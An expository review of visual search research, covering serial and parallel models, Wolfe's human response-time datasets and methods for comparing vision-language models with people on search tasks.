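One objection to pooling is that it discards the target's position, so people who detected a target from pooled information should need extra time to locate it. Liesefeld and Müller (2019), in *A theoretical attempt to revive the serial/parallel-search dichotomy*, cite a direct comparison that found the opposite. The objection is stronger against pooling across a whole display than against pooling within many small regions, because a response from a small region gives an approximate position.

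### Searching by moving the eyes

If people can't identify a crowded item in the periphery, they can move their eyes. Researchers had often dismissed eye movements as an explanation for search slopes because a fixation lasts about 250 milliseconds and each extra item usually adds less than 90 milliseconds to the search time. That argument assumes people look at the items one by one.

In 2017 Johan Hulleman and Christian Olivers proposed a theory based on fixations instead of items. As Hulleman, Lund and Skarratt (2019) describe it in *Medium versus difficult visual search*, the observer can decide whether the target is there only within an area around the centre of gaze, called the functional visual field. This field is larger when the target is easier to tell from the distractors. The observer processes everything inside it simultaneously, then moves their gaze after 250 milliseconds, avoiding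 the last four areas visited. If they haven't found the target once their fixations have covered at least 85 per cent of the display, they answer "absent".

Hulleman and Olivers simulated three searches, changing only the size of the field processed in each fixation. A field of up to 30 items worked best for finding a tilted line among vertical ones, and a field of up to seven for finding a T among Ls. For finding a pair of squares among rotated copies, the field held a single item. If successive fields never overlapped, processing seven items per fixation would add only 36 milliseconds per item to a search of the whole display, so eye movements could produce slopes as shallow as the usual ones.

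The simulations also reproduced the finding that response times vary more when the target is absent in the two easier searches, but more when it is present in the hardest search. When the field covers only one item, the search is purely serial, and a serial scan predicts more variability with the target present. This might help explain why Treisman and Gelade found greater variability with the target present while Ward and McClelland found the reverse.

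Kieras and Meyer's simulations go into more detail. Each property of an item has its own chance of being visible, depending on the item's size and its distance from the centre of gaze:

P(visible) = Φ((s − θe) / 0.5)

Here s is the size of the item and e its distance from the centre of gaze, both in degrees, and θ is larger for properties that are harder to see. With the values Kieras and Meyer used for their conjunction search, a bar's colour is visible at 10 degrees on 99 per cent of fixations and its orientation on 69 per cent. In their search for a 2 among 5s, a digit's shape is visible about half the time at 5 degrees and almost never at 10. Crowding then occasionally swaps properties between neighbouring items.

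The simulated person's next step depends on the task. In the colour search, the best strategy is to keep the eyes still and answer after one look. In the search for a 2, the eyes keep moving to the nearest item whose shape is still unknown, until a 2 turns up or every item looks like a 5.

The conjunction search needed a more complex strategy. Swapping red and vertical between neighbours often created a red vertical bar that wasn't there, and a simulated person who trusted every such bar made far too many false alarms. Kieras and Meyer therefore had the simulated person look directly at an apparent target before answering "present". This slowed target-absent trials too much, so they added a limit of three eye movements. They also added a check before an early "absent" answer, because the simulation was still too fast in the smallest displays. The final versions accounted for 98 per cent of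 the variation in mean response times across the three tasks and 95 per cent of the variation in error rates, without any shifts of attention separate from eye movements.

In these simulations, illusory conjunctions come from crowding, and much of the delay in conjunction search comes from guarding against these errors. This account is a plausible alternative to feature integration theory, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kieras and Meyer chose the strategies and visibility values to fit the results. Nobody had recorded the participants' eye movements, and participants had been told to keep looking at the central cross. The simulations also don't explain why varied distractors make search harder, since they treat any known distractor as irrelevant. People still do worse with more items when a display lasts only 100 milliseconds, so eye movements can't be the only cause of set-size effects.

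### Serial and parallel models in direct competition

Since mean response times rarely distinguish serial from parallel models, the whole distribution of response times gives a stricter test.

The simplest serial model predicts too little overlap between the response times for "present" and "absent" answers. If people always check all 18 items before answering "absent", nearly all their "absent" answers should be slower than most of their "present" ones. But in the data that Kieras and Meyer also used, the two distributions overlap a great deal. Adding an independent timer that ends the search doesn't solve the problem. When finding a target would take longer than a typical "absent" answer, the timer should run out first about half the time, causing a miss. A large overlap therefore implies many misses, but people make few.

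Moran and colleagues solved this in a version of Guided Search with a quit unit, which competes with the items for selection. Each rejected distractor strengthens the unit, and if the unit is selected, the observer answers "absent". The model has eight free parameters, which stay the same at every set size, and it fitted the distributions and error rates in all three standard tasks.

The same group then tested it against a parallel model, in which evidence about every item accumulates at the same time towards a "target" or "distractor" boundary. The observer answers "present" as soon as any item reaches the "target" boundary, and can answer "absent" before all the items have reached the "distractor" boundary. The model had 13 adjustable parameters. Its capacity could be limited or unlimited, and its boundaries could change with set size.

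The serial model nevertheless fitted better for seven of the nine people who searched for a 2 among 5s, nine of the ten in the conjunction search and eight of the nine in the colour search, even though the comparison did not penalise the parallel model for its extra flexibility. In the two slower searches, the parallel model wrongly predicted that false alarms would increase with set size, since each extra distractor is another item that could be mistaken for the target.

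A serial model won in the colour search, the standard example of parallel processing, but it has a parallel first stage that ranks all the items. The target ranks first if it is present, and if the first item is a distractor, the observer almost always stops at once. The contest was therefore about what happens after this ranking. It also tested only one kind of parallel model, on displays that stayed in view. Liesefeld and Müller, who both took part, describe the serial model's advantage as slight.

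### Priority guidance and clump scanning

Liesefeld and Müller nevertheless think researchers were wrong to give up the idea of two kinds of search. They propose separating the two kinds by how people choose where to attend, since search slopes can't separate them.

In priority guidance, attention goes to one item at a time, wherever the priority map is most active. In clump scanning, people process a group of neighbouring items in parallel and then move to the next group in a regular order, such as clockwise. Pashler (1987) proposed a similar search in clumps. People can't easily combine the two methods because the items with the highest priority are usually scattered, while the items in a clump have to be close together.

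Priority guidance works well when the target stands out. When the target barely stands out, noise keeps drawing attention to distractors, sometimes repeatedly to the same ones, and the observer can never be sure that the target is absent. A systematic scan is then safer, and it is quick when there are few items.

People might try priority guidance first and start scanning only if it fails, which could explain why some searches have a flat slope when the target is present and a steep one when it is absent. But Liesefeld and Müller acknowledge that priority guidance alone can produce the same result. Their proposal will be hard to test until experimenters can tell which method a person is using without relying on the response times the proposal is supposed to explain.

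### Recording attention as it moves

Electrical recordings can track attention more directly. The N2pc is a brain response on the side opposite an attended item, so it should switch sides if attention moves from an item on the left to one on the right. In *Visual attention*, Woodman (2026) cites experiments with Steven Luck that recorded such switches as people examined one possible target after another.

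Woodman also explains why the brain might need to select one object at a time. Some cells in visual area V4 respond to a region about 5 degrees wide, which in a crowded display contains several objects. A cell might fire strongly for a red vertical bar and weakly for a green horizontal one. With both bars in its region, it fires at about the average of the two rates, which doesn't indicate which colour goes with which orientation. If a monkey attends to one of the bars, the cell fires almost as if that bar were alone. This is good evidence that attention can resolve the ambiguity, though it doesn't show that people have to resolve it for every item in a search.

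Recordings from conjunction search also provide evidence against a scan. In one experiment, a competing item on the opposite side from the target slowed the search and delayed the N2pc to the target. If attention had shifted to the competitor first, it should have produced an earlier N2pc to that item. None appeared, even on the slowest eighth of trials, which suggests that the two items competed in parallel.

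Timing is another difficulty for a strict item-by-item scan. Liesefeld and Müller cite recent estimates that attention stays on an item for 50 to 60 milliseconds, much less than the older estimates of 150 to 300. But some searches have target-absent slopes as shallow as 2.9 milliseconds per item, so even at 50 milliseconds per stop, attention would have to cover about 17 items at once. The recordings show that attention can move from item to item, but it almost certainly doesn't do so in every search with a measurable slope.

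### The exchange over *Visual Attention in Crisis*

Rosenholtz thinks these problems extend well beyond visual search. For a year she banned the word "attention" in her laboratory, so everyone had to say more exactly what they meant. In *Visual Attention in Crisis* she compares the field to astronomy before Copernicus, when astronomers kept the Earth at the centre by adding circles to the planets' orbits. People can grasp a scene at a glance, which is hard to explain if they need attention to join a colour to a shape, so researchers added a diffuse form of attention. They also added attention to features, attention divided between tasks, and several spotlights of attention at once, without specifying how these fit together.

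She accepts that perception has limits beyond those of peripheral vision. For example, people can fail to notice something in plain view when they are busy with another task. She proposes that all perception involves performing a task, and that there is a limit on how complex the task can be. When a task exceeds the limit, the brain does a simpler version of it, less well.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 30 commentaries on the article, and most of those that addressed the question denied that there was a crisis or a need to start again. Wolfe accepted that peripheral vision had distorted some search experiments, but argued that any plausible model of search still needs selective attention, and that similar limits exist at the centre of gaze. Carrasco replied that her laboratory had controlled for such perceptual factors for decades, and that kinds of attention differ in timing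 and effects. Others thought a single theory was the wrong goal because attention is a family of mechanisms.

Alban Bornet, Michael Herzog and Adrien Doerig criticised Rosenholtz's alternative for starting from a model they considered refuted, the Texture Tiling Model. They said the model discards information that people need to recognise some high-contrast images of faces, and can't explain how grouping affects fine judgements of alignment. Other commentators said that "task complexity" was too vague to test.

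Rosenholtz replied that she had proposed a new account of an attention-like limit, though many of her critics had assumed she wanted to abolish attention. She questioned the alignment test but accepted that the Texture Tiling Model, like Copernicus's model, was wrong in some respects. She argued that her case against the older interpretation of search rests on experiments in peripheral vision and does not depend on the model. She cited a study of ten kinds of search in which peripheral vision explained 75 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and another whose predictions for five new pairs of searches were correct. She also cautioned against assuming that attention explains the remaining 25 per cent.

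She also noted that hardly any of the commentaries had defended feature integration theory. Its central claim still has supporters elsewhere, including Woodman, who in 2026 described binding the features of an attended object as one of attention's key roles. The critics have a strong case that slow conjunction search is not good evidence for that claim, because noise, crowding and eye movements can each make search slower or less accurate. But the recordings from V4 support a role for attention in binding, and they don't depend on search slopes.

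Rosenholtz's alternative is at an earlier stage. She agreed that she still needed a precise measure of task complexity and suggested how to test one. A researcher could calculate the complexity of each dual task using only a candidate for the brain's visual representation, such as the one inside a trained neural network. The pairs of tasks that people find hard to combine should be more complex.

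## The human baseline in numbers

Researchers who disagree about why conjunction search is slow still use much the same measurements of how steep human slopes are, how much they vary, and when people give up or make mistakes. Testing whether a machine searches like a person requires these measurements too. The best figures come from Jeremy Wolfe's laboratory, which published a broad survey of its own experiments in 1998 and a much denser dataset on three tasks in 2010.

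### A million trials

For the 1998 survey, Wolfe pooled 2,500 sessions from ten years of experiments. In each session one person did one task for 300 to 500 trials, which makes about a million trials in all. Roughly 650 people took part, most of them young adults with little practice at searching. Every session produced one slope for displays with a target and one for displays without:

| | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) |
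|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Median | 8.4 | 20.1 |
| Mean | 14.6 | 33.0 |
| 90th percentile | 37.0 | 82.0 |

The means are well above the medians because a few sessions had very steep slopes, up to 207 milliseconds per item with a target and 476 without. Slopes this steep probably mean that people had to look directly at the items. Wolfe estimates slopes of about 150 and 300 when people have to fixate every item to identify it, as with small, crowded triplets of letters.

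The slopes form a single cluster, with one peak and a long tail, though one might expect two clusters if parallel and serial search were distinct kinds. Wolfe found no gap even when he counted the slopes between 0 and 25 milliseconds per item in one-millisecond steps, or when he included only feature and spatial-configuration searches. Many researchers had been calling a search parallel if its slope was below about 10 milliseconds per item, but the distribution shows no boundary at that value.

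The single peak doesn't prove that all searches use one mechanism, since two broad, overlapping clusters can also produce a single peak. The exact shape of the distribution depends on which searches the laboratory chose to study. Almost half the sessions were conjunction searches, so the percentiles don't show how common steep slopes are in search generally.

### Why a slope does not identify the task

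The average slopes for feature, conjunction and spatial-configuration searches differed reliably, so someone who knows the task can roughly predict the slope. Inferring the task from the slope doesn't work because the ranges overlap. A conjunction search could produce a slope of either 5 or 15 milliseconds per item, although 5 is unlikely in a spatial-configuration search and 15 is unlikely in a feature search.

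The inference also depends on how common each task is. If a fifth of the sessions of each type had slopes between 5 and 10, about 98 of the 490 feature sessions and 244 of the 1,218 conjunction sessions in Wolfe's collection would fall in that range. A slope picked at random from the range would have a 71 per cent chance of coming from a conjunction search. In a collection with equal numbers of each type, the chance would be 50 per cent, even though people would be searching in the same way.

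In *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) repeated the warning against using slopes to label tasks as serial or parallel, but defended slopes against broader criticism by Árni Kristjánsson. This seems right, because if the same people have a much steeper slope in one task than in another, the difference needs explaining even if neither slope reveals the mechanism.

Slope ratios vary just as widely. The average in the 1998 survey was 2.26 (calculated from logarithms because a few ratios were very large), a little above the 2 expected from a serial self-terminating search. But a tenth of the sessions had ratios of 1.0 or less and another tenth had ratios of 5.6 or more, so 2 is a poor prediction for any one session.

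The ratio also depends on the task. Wolfe set aside sessions with target-present slopes below 1 millisecond per item, because dividing by a number near zero makes the ratio meaningless. The ratio averaged 1.7 for the remaining feature searches, 2.9 for conjunction searches and 2.8 for spatial-configuration searches. Among sessions with target-present slopes between 15 and 60 milliseconds per item, the ratios were 2.1 for conjunctions and 2.6 for spatial configurations.

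This is hard to reconcile with the idea that tasks differ only in how strongly the target stands out, which predicts that two tasks with the same target-present slope should also have the same target-absent slope. People seem to give up sooner on some kinds of display than on others. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, since errors tended to be rarest in feature searches, where people gave up soonest. A shallow slope with a ratio well below 2 may therefore be better evidence of a feature search than a shallow slope alone.

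### Three tasks in depth

*Reaction time distributions constrain models of visual search* (Wolfe, Palmer and Horowitz, 2010) reports about 112,000 trials on just the three standard tasks. Nine people did the colour search, ten did the conjunction search, and nine looked for a 2 among 5s. Each person did about 4,000 trials, or about 500 per condition, with displays of 3, 6, 12 or 18 items. The display stayed on the screen until the person answered, and they received feedback after every trial.

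The dataset is public, and several of the models described earlier were built to fit it. Kieras and Meyer reanalysed it and obtained these averages:

| Task | Slope, target present (ms per item) | Slope, target absent (ms per item) | Slope ratio | Highest miss rate at any set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | −1 | – | 3.1% |
| Colour and orientation | 9 | 26 | 2.8 | 4.9% |
| 2 among 5s | 43 | 95 | 2.2 | 9.3% |

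By the old rule of 10 milliseconds per item, the conjunction search would count as parallel when the target is present and serial when it is absent.

The intercepts differ too. With a target present, they are 395 milliseconds for colour, 483 for the conjunction and 574 for the 2 among 5s. The harder tasks therefore take longer even before extra items add time, and a model could reproduce all the slopes without matching the intercepts. At 18 items, the fitted lines give target-present times of about 413, 645 and 1,348 milliseconds, in the same order.

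### What the distributions add

Palmer and colleagues found that the fastest responses to a 2 among 5s took about as long in large displays as in small ones. This makes sense if people sometimes find the 2 straight away, however many 5s there are. Extra 5s stretched the distribution of response times towards slower times, so the slope of 43 milliseconds per item does not mean that each extra 5 delayed every response. When there was no 2, extra 5s moved the whole distribution later as well as spreading it out. In the colour search, the distributions looked much the same at every set size.

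A simple serial scan doesn't reproduce the shape of human response-time distributions. Since the scan can end at any item, its target-present times should spread almost evenly between fast and slow. In a simulation that Moran and colleagues describe, the distribution changes from peaked to nearly rectangular as items are added. Human distributions get wider, but Wolfe and colleagues found that after rescaling they keep the same shape at every set size.

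To describe the shapes more exactly, Palmer and colleagues fitted four mathematical functions to each person's data. The best fit came from the ex-Gaussian, which treats each response time as the sum of two parts. One part follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other follows an exponential curve, which produces the long tail of slow responses, and has mean τ. For the total:

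mean = μ + τ

variance = σ² + τ²

Suppose σ is 50 milliseconds in two conditions. The first has a μ of 600 and a τ of 100, and the second has a μ of 500 and a τ of 200. Both have a mean of 700 milliseconds, but the standard deviation is about 112 in the first and 206 in the second.

In the colour search, none of the three numbers changed reliably with set size, but all three did in the other two tasks. Psychologists have disagreed about which of the curve's two parts reflects the decision and which reflects everything else. In these data, the exponential part mostly rose and fell with the mean, so it seems to reflect the search itself. A search with no memory for rejected items would produce exponential search times, though other processes could as well.

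The gamma, another of the functions, describes a response time as the sum of several steps with exponentially distributed durations. If each shift of attention were one such step, the number of steps should increase with set size, but it mostly stayed at two or three. Palmer and colleagues point out that this counts against only one version of a serial model, because shifts of attention need not have exponentially distributed durations.

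Many researchers discard any response time that is too many standard deviations from the mean, but when the distribution is skewed, this removes far more slow responses than fast ones. Palmer and colleagues used fixed limits instead and discarded only 80 of nearly 112,000 trials.

### Deciding to stop

People don't seem to check every item or stop at a fixed time, so many models use a quitting threshold that changes with feedback. After a correct "absent" response, the observer searches for slightly less time on the next trial, and after a miss, the observer searches for longer.

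The sizes of the two adjustments determine how often the observer misses. Suppose a correct "absent" lowers the threshold by 10 milliseconds and a miss raises it by 190. The threshold settles when the decreases and increases balance, which requires 19 correct "absent" answers for every miss. If half the displays contain a target and false alarms are negligible, there are about 100 correct "absent" answers for every 100 targets, so the observer misses about 5 targets in 100.

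If only one display in ten contains a target, there are 900 correct "absent" answers for every 100 targets. Each of these answers makes the observer hastier, and the threshold settles only when the observer is missing 47 targets in 100. If only one display in a hundred contains a target, the threshold never settles, and the observer ends up answering "absent" almost immediately.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a serious concern in airport security and medical screening. But they don't stop looking altogether, so this simple rule can't be complete. People who search well when targets are common also tend to search well when they are rare, according to research cited in *Designing a test battery for real-world visual search* (Sherman, Clarke and Hughes, 2025).

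The rule also depends on people finding out about their misses, and outside the laboratory they often don't. *Mixing it up* (Wolfe, Hong and colleagues, 2025) discusses two findings that help explain how people decide when to stop without this feedback. Becker and colleagues changed how long people searched before quitting by changing how long targets took to find, without giving feedback on target-absent trials. Matan Mazor and Stephen Fleming found that people looking for a red dot need no practice to answer "absent" when every dot is blue. People apparently begin with a reasonable idea of when to stop and adjust it with experience.

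Wolfe, Hong and colleagues looked for the adjustment directly by comparing how long people took to correctly answer "absent" before and after a miss. People did each of several tasks in a separate block and then, in most experiments, did the same tasks mixed in random order. When the tasks were in separate blocks, people slowed down after a miss in three experiments and showed very little sign of slowing in a fourth. The slowing was weaker or absent when the tasks were mixed.

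Mixing the tasks hardly affected people's "absent" answers, which suggests that they don't need a run of similar trials to set their threshold. They may keep a separate threshold for each task, or set a new one each time from a quick impression of the display. Either way, a single threshold that moves up and down after each trial is too simple an explanation.

### Why misses increase with set size

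In the 2010 data, only the two slower searches showed the rise in misses, and false alarms averaged 1.4 per cent. Calculated from that false-alarm rate and the highest miss rate in each task, sensitivity (d′) falls from about 4.1 for colour to 3.5 for the 2 among 5s, while the criterion (c) rises from about 0.2 to 0.4. So in the hardest condition people were worse at telling the two kinds of display apart and more inclined to answer "absent". These figures are rough because they combine people with different error rates.

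Quitting too soon would explain this, and the response times offer some support. In large displays without a 2, the slow tail was shorter than expected, and these set sizes also had the most misses. Palmer and colleagues suggest that people abandoned some searches early, which would remove the longest times from the tail.

Kieras and Meyer think people may instead have failed to see the target. In their simulation, crowding sometimes makes the 2 look like a 5. If everything else looks like a 5 too, the simulated person answers "absent" without giving up early. They also tried limiting the number of eye movements, but this needed a different limit for at least three of the four set sizes, so they preferred crowding as the simpler explanation. In the colour search, the simulated person answers after one look and occasionally fails to register the red bar. Both explanations could be true, and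 a miss rate alone can't distinguish between them.

### What to expect from people

The following table combines the two datasets with the typical slopes Palmer and colleagues give for each task. The slopes are for displays with a target.

| Task | Slope (ms per item) | Slope ratio | Errors as items are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature search for a distinct colour | About 0 | Not meaningful near zero; about 1.7 for feature searches with measurable slopes | Misses stay at 2–3% |
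| Conjunction of colour and orientation | About 10 | 2 to 3 | Misses rise to about 5% |
| Spatial configuration, such as a 2 among 5s | 30 to 60 | 2.2 to 2.8 | Misses rise to about 9% |

False alarms should be rare and roughly constant in all three. The miss rates come from practised people searching displays of large, clear items, and harder displays can produce far more misses. In a study by Wolfe, Hong and colleagues, people searching for a green circle missed about 3 per cent of targets among blue distractors and over 30 per cent among green ovals. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 65 milliseconds per item, although the target was the same.

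The order of the three tasks is much more dependable than the exact values. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* gives a range of about 10 to 30 milliseconds per item for its conjunction search, depending on the person. In the 1998 survey, the results of people who did the same task twice correlated at only about 0.5, so one session is an unreliable measure of an individual's slope.

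Equipment and set size also affect search slopes. In *The effect of mood state on visual search times*, 33 people searched on smartphones, and their slopes were 57.3 milliseconds per distractor in a serial search and 8.8 in a pop-out search. The two searches differ as clearly as they do in the laboratory, but the pop-out slope is almost the same as the conjunction slope in the 2010 data. Pashler found that slope ratios also tend to be lower in small displays. Anyone comparing a machine with people should therefore test both on the same displays, over the same range of set sizes.

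There is less evidence for physical objects. Sherman and colleagues describe earlier studies in which search time rose linearly with set size when people looked for marbles under film canisters or picked LEGO pieces out of a tray. In the LEGO study, people were fastest when colour alone identified the targets, slower with a conjunction, and slowest when shape alone identified them, probably because the shapes of LEGO pieces are much more alike than their colours. The times are also hard to compare with those in the table because they include reaching for each piece and moving it.

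It may not be possible to count the items in a natural scene. Someone looking for a coffee mug at a picnic doesn't check every leaf on the trees, and there is no obvious set size to plot their search time against.

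## What replaces response time when the observer is a machine

A neural network that answers in a single pass does the same amount of computation for a display of 4 items as for one of 40, because the number of patches depends on the image's size, not its contents. The time this takes depends on the hardware and how busy it is, but not on how hard the target is to find. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) points out that response time therefore has no equivalent in a single pass. Researchers have to measure something else, and their choice determines which human data make a fair comparison.

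### Accuracy as items are added

The simplest substitute is the proportion of correct answers at each set size. Ordinary search experiments are poorly suited to comparing people and models on this measure, because the display stays in view until the person answers. People can compensate for the difficulty of larger displays by taking longer, so they make few mistakes. Wick puts their accuracy near 98 per cent throughout the feature and conjunction data from 2010. *Impact of active and latent concerns about COVID-19 on attention* reports averages between 94 and 99 per cent. A model whose accuracy falls with set size therefore looks much worse than people, even though people also find larger displays harder.

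Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of vision-language models with people's response times in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. Across 37 geometric concepts, the models tended to be less accurate on those that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.73. This shows that similar problems are hard for people and models, but not how accurate people would be without the extra time.

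Limiting how long people see an image can keep their accuracy below ceiling, which leaves room to compare it with a model's. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, showed people each image for 1.5 or 3 seconds, covered it with a white mask and asked which quarter had contained the target. People were right 98 per cent of the time when a digit had a unique colour, but only 64 per cent of the time when they had to find a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, of the same colour. But 3 seconds is enough for about 12 fixations, so people were still moving their eyes to search. A masked display of 100 or 200 milliseconds would be closer to a single pass.

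The maximum rule predicts a fall in accuracy even for an observer with unlimited capacity, so such a fall is not evidence of item-by-item search. A model's results suggest limited capacity only if its accuracy falls by more than the rule predicts.

### Location error

Burden and colleagues also asked models for the target's coordinates in a 400-by-400-pixel image, and measured the distance from the answer to the target's centre. This distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess. The human equivalent would be pointing to where the target was after a brief display, but their participants only chose which quarter of the image it was in.

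The average distance is misleading when a model gives no usable answer. Burden and colleagues scored a refusal as 566 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal. In a search for the largest circle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, refused on 39 per cent of the trials with the smallest size difference. Those refusals alone would add about 222 pixels to its average error, whereas a program that always pointed at the middle of the image would have an average error of only about 153 pixels. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B gave coordinates outside the image on 53 per cent of the easiest trials but under 2 per cent of the hardest. Refusals and impossible coordinates therefore need separate counts.

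Asking which quarter of the image contains the target avoids this problem, but the model may favour one quarter. In the hardest digit search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the bottom-left quarter 58 per cent of the time, though targets were about equally common in all four. Experimenters should balance the target's location and report accuracy for each quarter.

### Recurrent steps and glimpses

A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself over many steps, so its answer develops over time. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, trained such networks to produce a measure of uncertainty, ε, along with each answer. They then added up the uncertainty over all the steps:

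ξ = ∫ ε(t) dt, from step 0 to step T

The score ξ is high when a recurrent network stays uncertain for many time steps. In one task, the network had to decide whether two dots were on the same object, and ξ rose as the dots moved further apart. People's response times rise in the same way, although Goetschalckx and colleagues did not train the network on human response times. The comparable experiment with people is one in which the display stays in view. The method doesn't work for ordinary feedforward networks or transformers, the type of network behind most vision-language models, because they have no such time steps.

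Human response times also include steps the network doesn't perform. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses data from people who labelled each picture by clicking one of ten words arranged around it. Finding the word and moving the mouse may have added about a second. For the 60 per cent of pictures that people labelled fastest, the rank correlation between human and network times was only 0.15, partly because those times varied so little. This problem affects search slopes less, because the time needed to respond mostly changes the intercept.

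Other systems inspect an image in several glimpses, by zooming in or by moving a simulated gaze. The number of glimpses corresponds to the number of fixations in a human eye-tracking experiment, but it depends heavily on the search method the designers provide. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) compares a method that only zooms in on one region after another with one that can also have a second model inspect the tiles of a grid in parallel. The same image could take many steps with the first method and few with the second. *VisLens* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure processing time, because search methods all gain accuracy through extra processing and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. A count of glimpses likewise means little without the size of each glimpse and the total computation.

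### Reasoning tokens

Many recent models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, and the number varies from trial to trial. Wick used this number as a measure of effort and calculated slopes in tokens per item. The matching human condition is again a display that stays in view, because in both cases the observer controls when the search ends. Tokens and milliseconds have no common scale, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

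Most of the evidence for this measure comes from reasoning tasks other than search. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, describe a 2025 study in which Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared human response times with the length of a model's reasoning. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems within a task and was 0.97 across tasks. Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that models also write at length about trivial problems such as 2 + 2, so the length may only reflect a learned style. Hu and Wang tested this with easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems. The harder version produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a learned style alone doesn't easily explain. But they also cite evidence that models trained to imitate another model's reasoning still write long traces, and that the lengths of these traces match human response times much less well. Token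 count may therefore be a useful measure for some models but not others.

In visual search, a model might write more about a display with more items because there is more to describe. Wick accepts that this could explain part of the slope. For written problems, researchers can correct for length statistically, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) does for both human times and token counts. That correction doesn't work here, because the number of things to describe is the set size. Feature search is a partial control, since its displays contain just as many items. Wick found slopes of at most 0.5 tokens per item in feature search, so the models were not describing every item in every display. They might still do so when they fail to spot the target at once, and only reading the reasoning would show whether they do.

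Some models can also skip reasoning. When Wick asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find a T among Ls, it used three or four tokens at every set size and was always right. The flat line shows only that the model did not reason in writing, so it is not evidence of pop-out. Wick recommends giving every model the same fixed reasoning budget. Hu and Wang's results suggest that this may not be enough, because in the two models they tested, the effort setting acted mainly as an upper limit and hardly changed the number of tokens used for arithmetic. Experimenters should also report accuracy and the share of trials with any reasoning, and should not calculate a token slope for a model that rarely reasons.

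### Confounds in the display and the question

Adding items to an image of fixed size leaves less of the image for each one. If a network divides the image into 256 patches, there are 64 patches per item with 4 items but only 4 with 64 items. Shrinking the items to fit would make this worse. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) kept their squares 49 pixels wide at every set size from 4 to 256. But their images were 1,920 pixels wide, and a model that halved their width before processing would reduce each square to less than 25 pixels wide.

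Wick's resolution control blurred the image without changing the arrangement of the letters, which removed the detail that distinguishes a T from an L but preserved the colours. If the models needed extra tokens mainly to make out small letters, they should have used the fewest on sharp images. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp images as on mildly blurred ones, and its token count rose only when the blur was extreme. Poor resolution was therefore probably not the main reason that model needed extra tokens.

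Blurring doesn't control for crowding, because the items stay equally close together. Researchers can vary spacing separately from the number of items, as Budny and colleagues did in a counting task with one to eight shapes that either overlapped or stood apart. They can also use Eckstein's method of keeping all the items on the screen and marking the ones that might be the target. Close spacing can also make a search easier. Burden and colleagues used no more than 17 distractors in a search for an oddly lit sphere, because in a tight cluster the target would have stood out from its neighbours.

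An observer can sometimes tell from colour alone whether the target is present. In Zhang and colleagues' basic conjunction search, the target was a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. Under their rule for filling the displays, a display of four items has three yellow items if the target is present and two if it is absent, so an observer could answer correctly by counting yellow items, without binding colour to shape. With 128 items, the counts are 65 and 64. An observer who used this shortcut would therefore do well in small displays and badly in large ones, much like one with a real limit on binding. A model that has never seen the displays is unlikely to know the rule, but a network trained on them could learn it. Varying the proportions of the colours at random would remove the clue.

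The wording of the question can change along with the display. In a search asymmetry test, Wick asked either "Is there a tilted bar?" or "Is there a vertical bar?", so any difference between the two searches might come from the wording. Asking whether one bar differs from the rest would work for both. Even small changes to a prompt can matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models four labelled examples before the test, then repeated the test with different examples. About a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs, though some of this was random variation. Experimenters should use several wordings in every condition and report how much the results vary.

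Finally, accuracy is uninformative near its limits. A model that scores 100 per cent may still have capacity to spare, and extra distractors can't lower a score that is already at chance. In Burden and colleagues' search for the largest circle, Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy barely changed with the number of distractors, but only because the model was guessing. A pilot test can identify displays that are neither too easy nor too hard. Burden and colleagues gave people twice as long for the digit search, which had up to 99 distractors, to keep it about as hard as their other tasks.

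### Two models with the same accuracy

A model that is unsure may default to one answer. Suppose two models each search equal numbers of displays with and without a target:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10% | 58% |
| False alarms | 50% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.85 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.64 | 1.13 |
| Accuracy with a neutral criterion | 74% | 82% |

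Model A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, so its d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. Model B's rates are 0.42 and 0.02, so its d′ is −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85. Model B is better at telling the two kinds of display apart, but its strong tendency to answer "absent" cancels out the advantage. Model A tends to answer "present". The last row shows the accuracy, Φ(d′/2), that each model would have if it favoured neither answer.

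Averaging the two models' rates before calculating d′ gives a hit rate of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26. The resulting d′ is 1.06, lower than either model's own, and the criterion is 0.12, which hides both biases. Each model therefore needs its own analysis.

These numbers are realistic. Zhang and colleagues found error patterns like model A's in one conjunction search and like model B's in another. Kim and colleagues found that when people judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated, their criterion was near zero at every age, while the models' criteria ranged from −1.10 to 1.45. Claude Fable 5 had a higher d′ than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.41 against 3.13) but lower accuracy (88.6 per cent against 92.8) because it called too many real photographs AI-generated.

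A d′ below zero means that a model answers "present" more often when the target is missing than when it is present. Bias can't explain this, because a preference for one answer shifts the responses to both kinds of item in the same direction (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). A negative d′ suggests instead that the model is using its evidence the wrong way round.

### Designing a sound comparison

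A comparison that deals with these problems would have the following features:

- **The same images.** People and models search identical displays, with equivalent instructions and examples. Zhang and colleagues did this with 6,300 images and 1,250 people.
- **A matching time limit.** People see brief, masked displays if the model answers in a single pass, and displays that stay in view if it can reason first.
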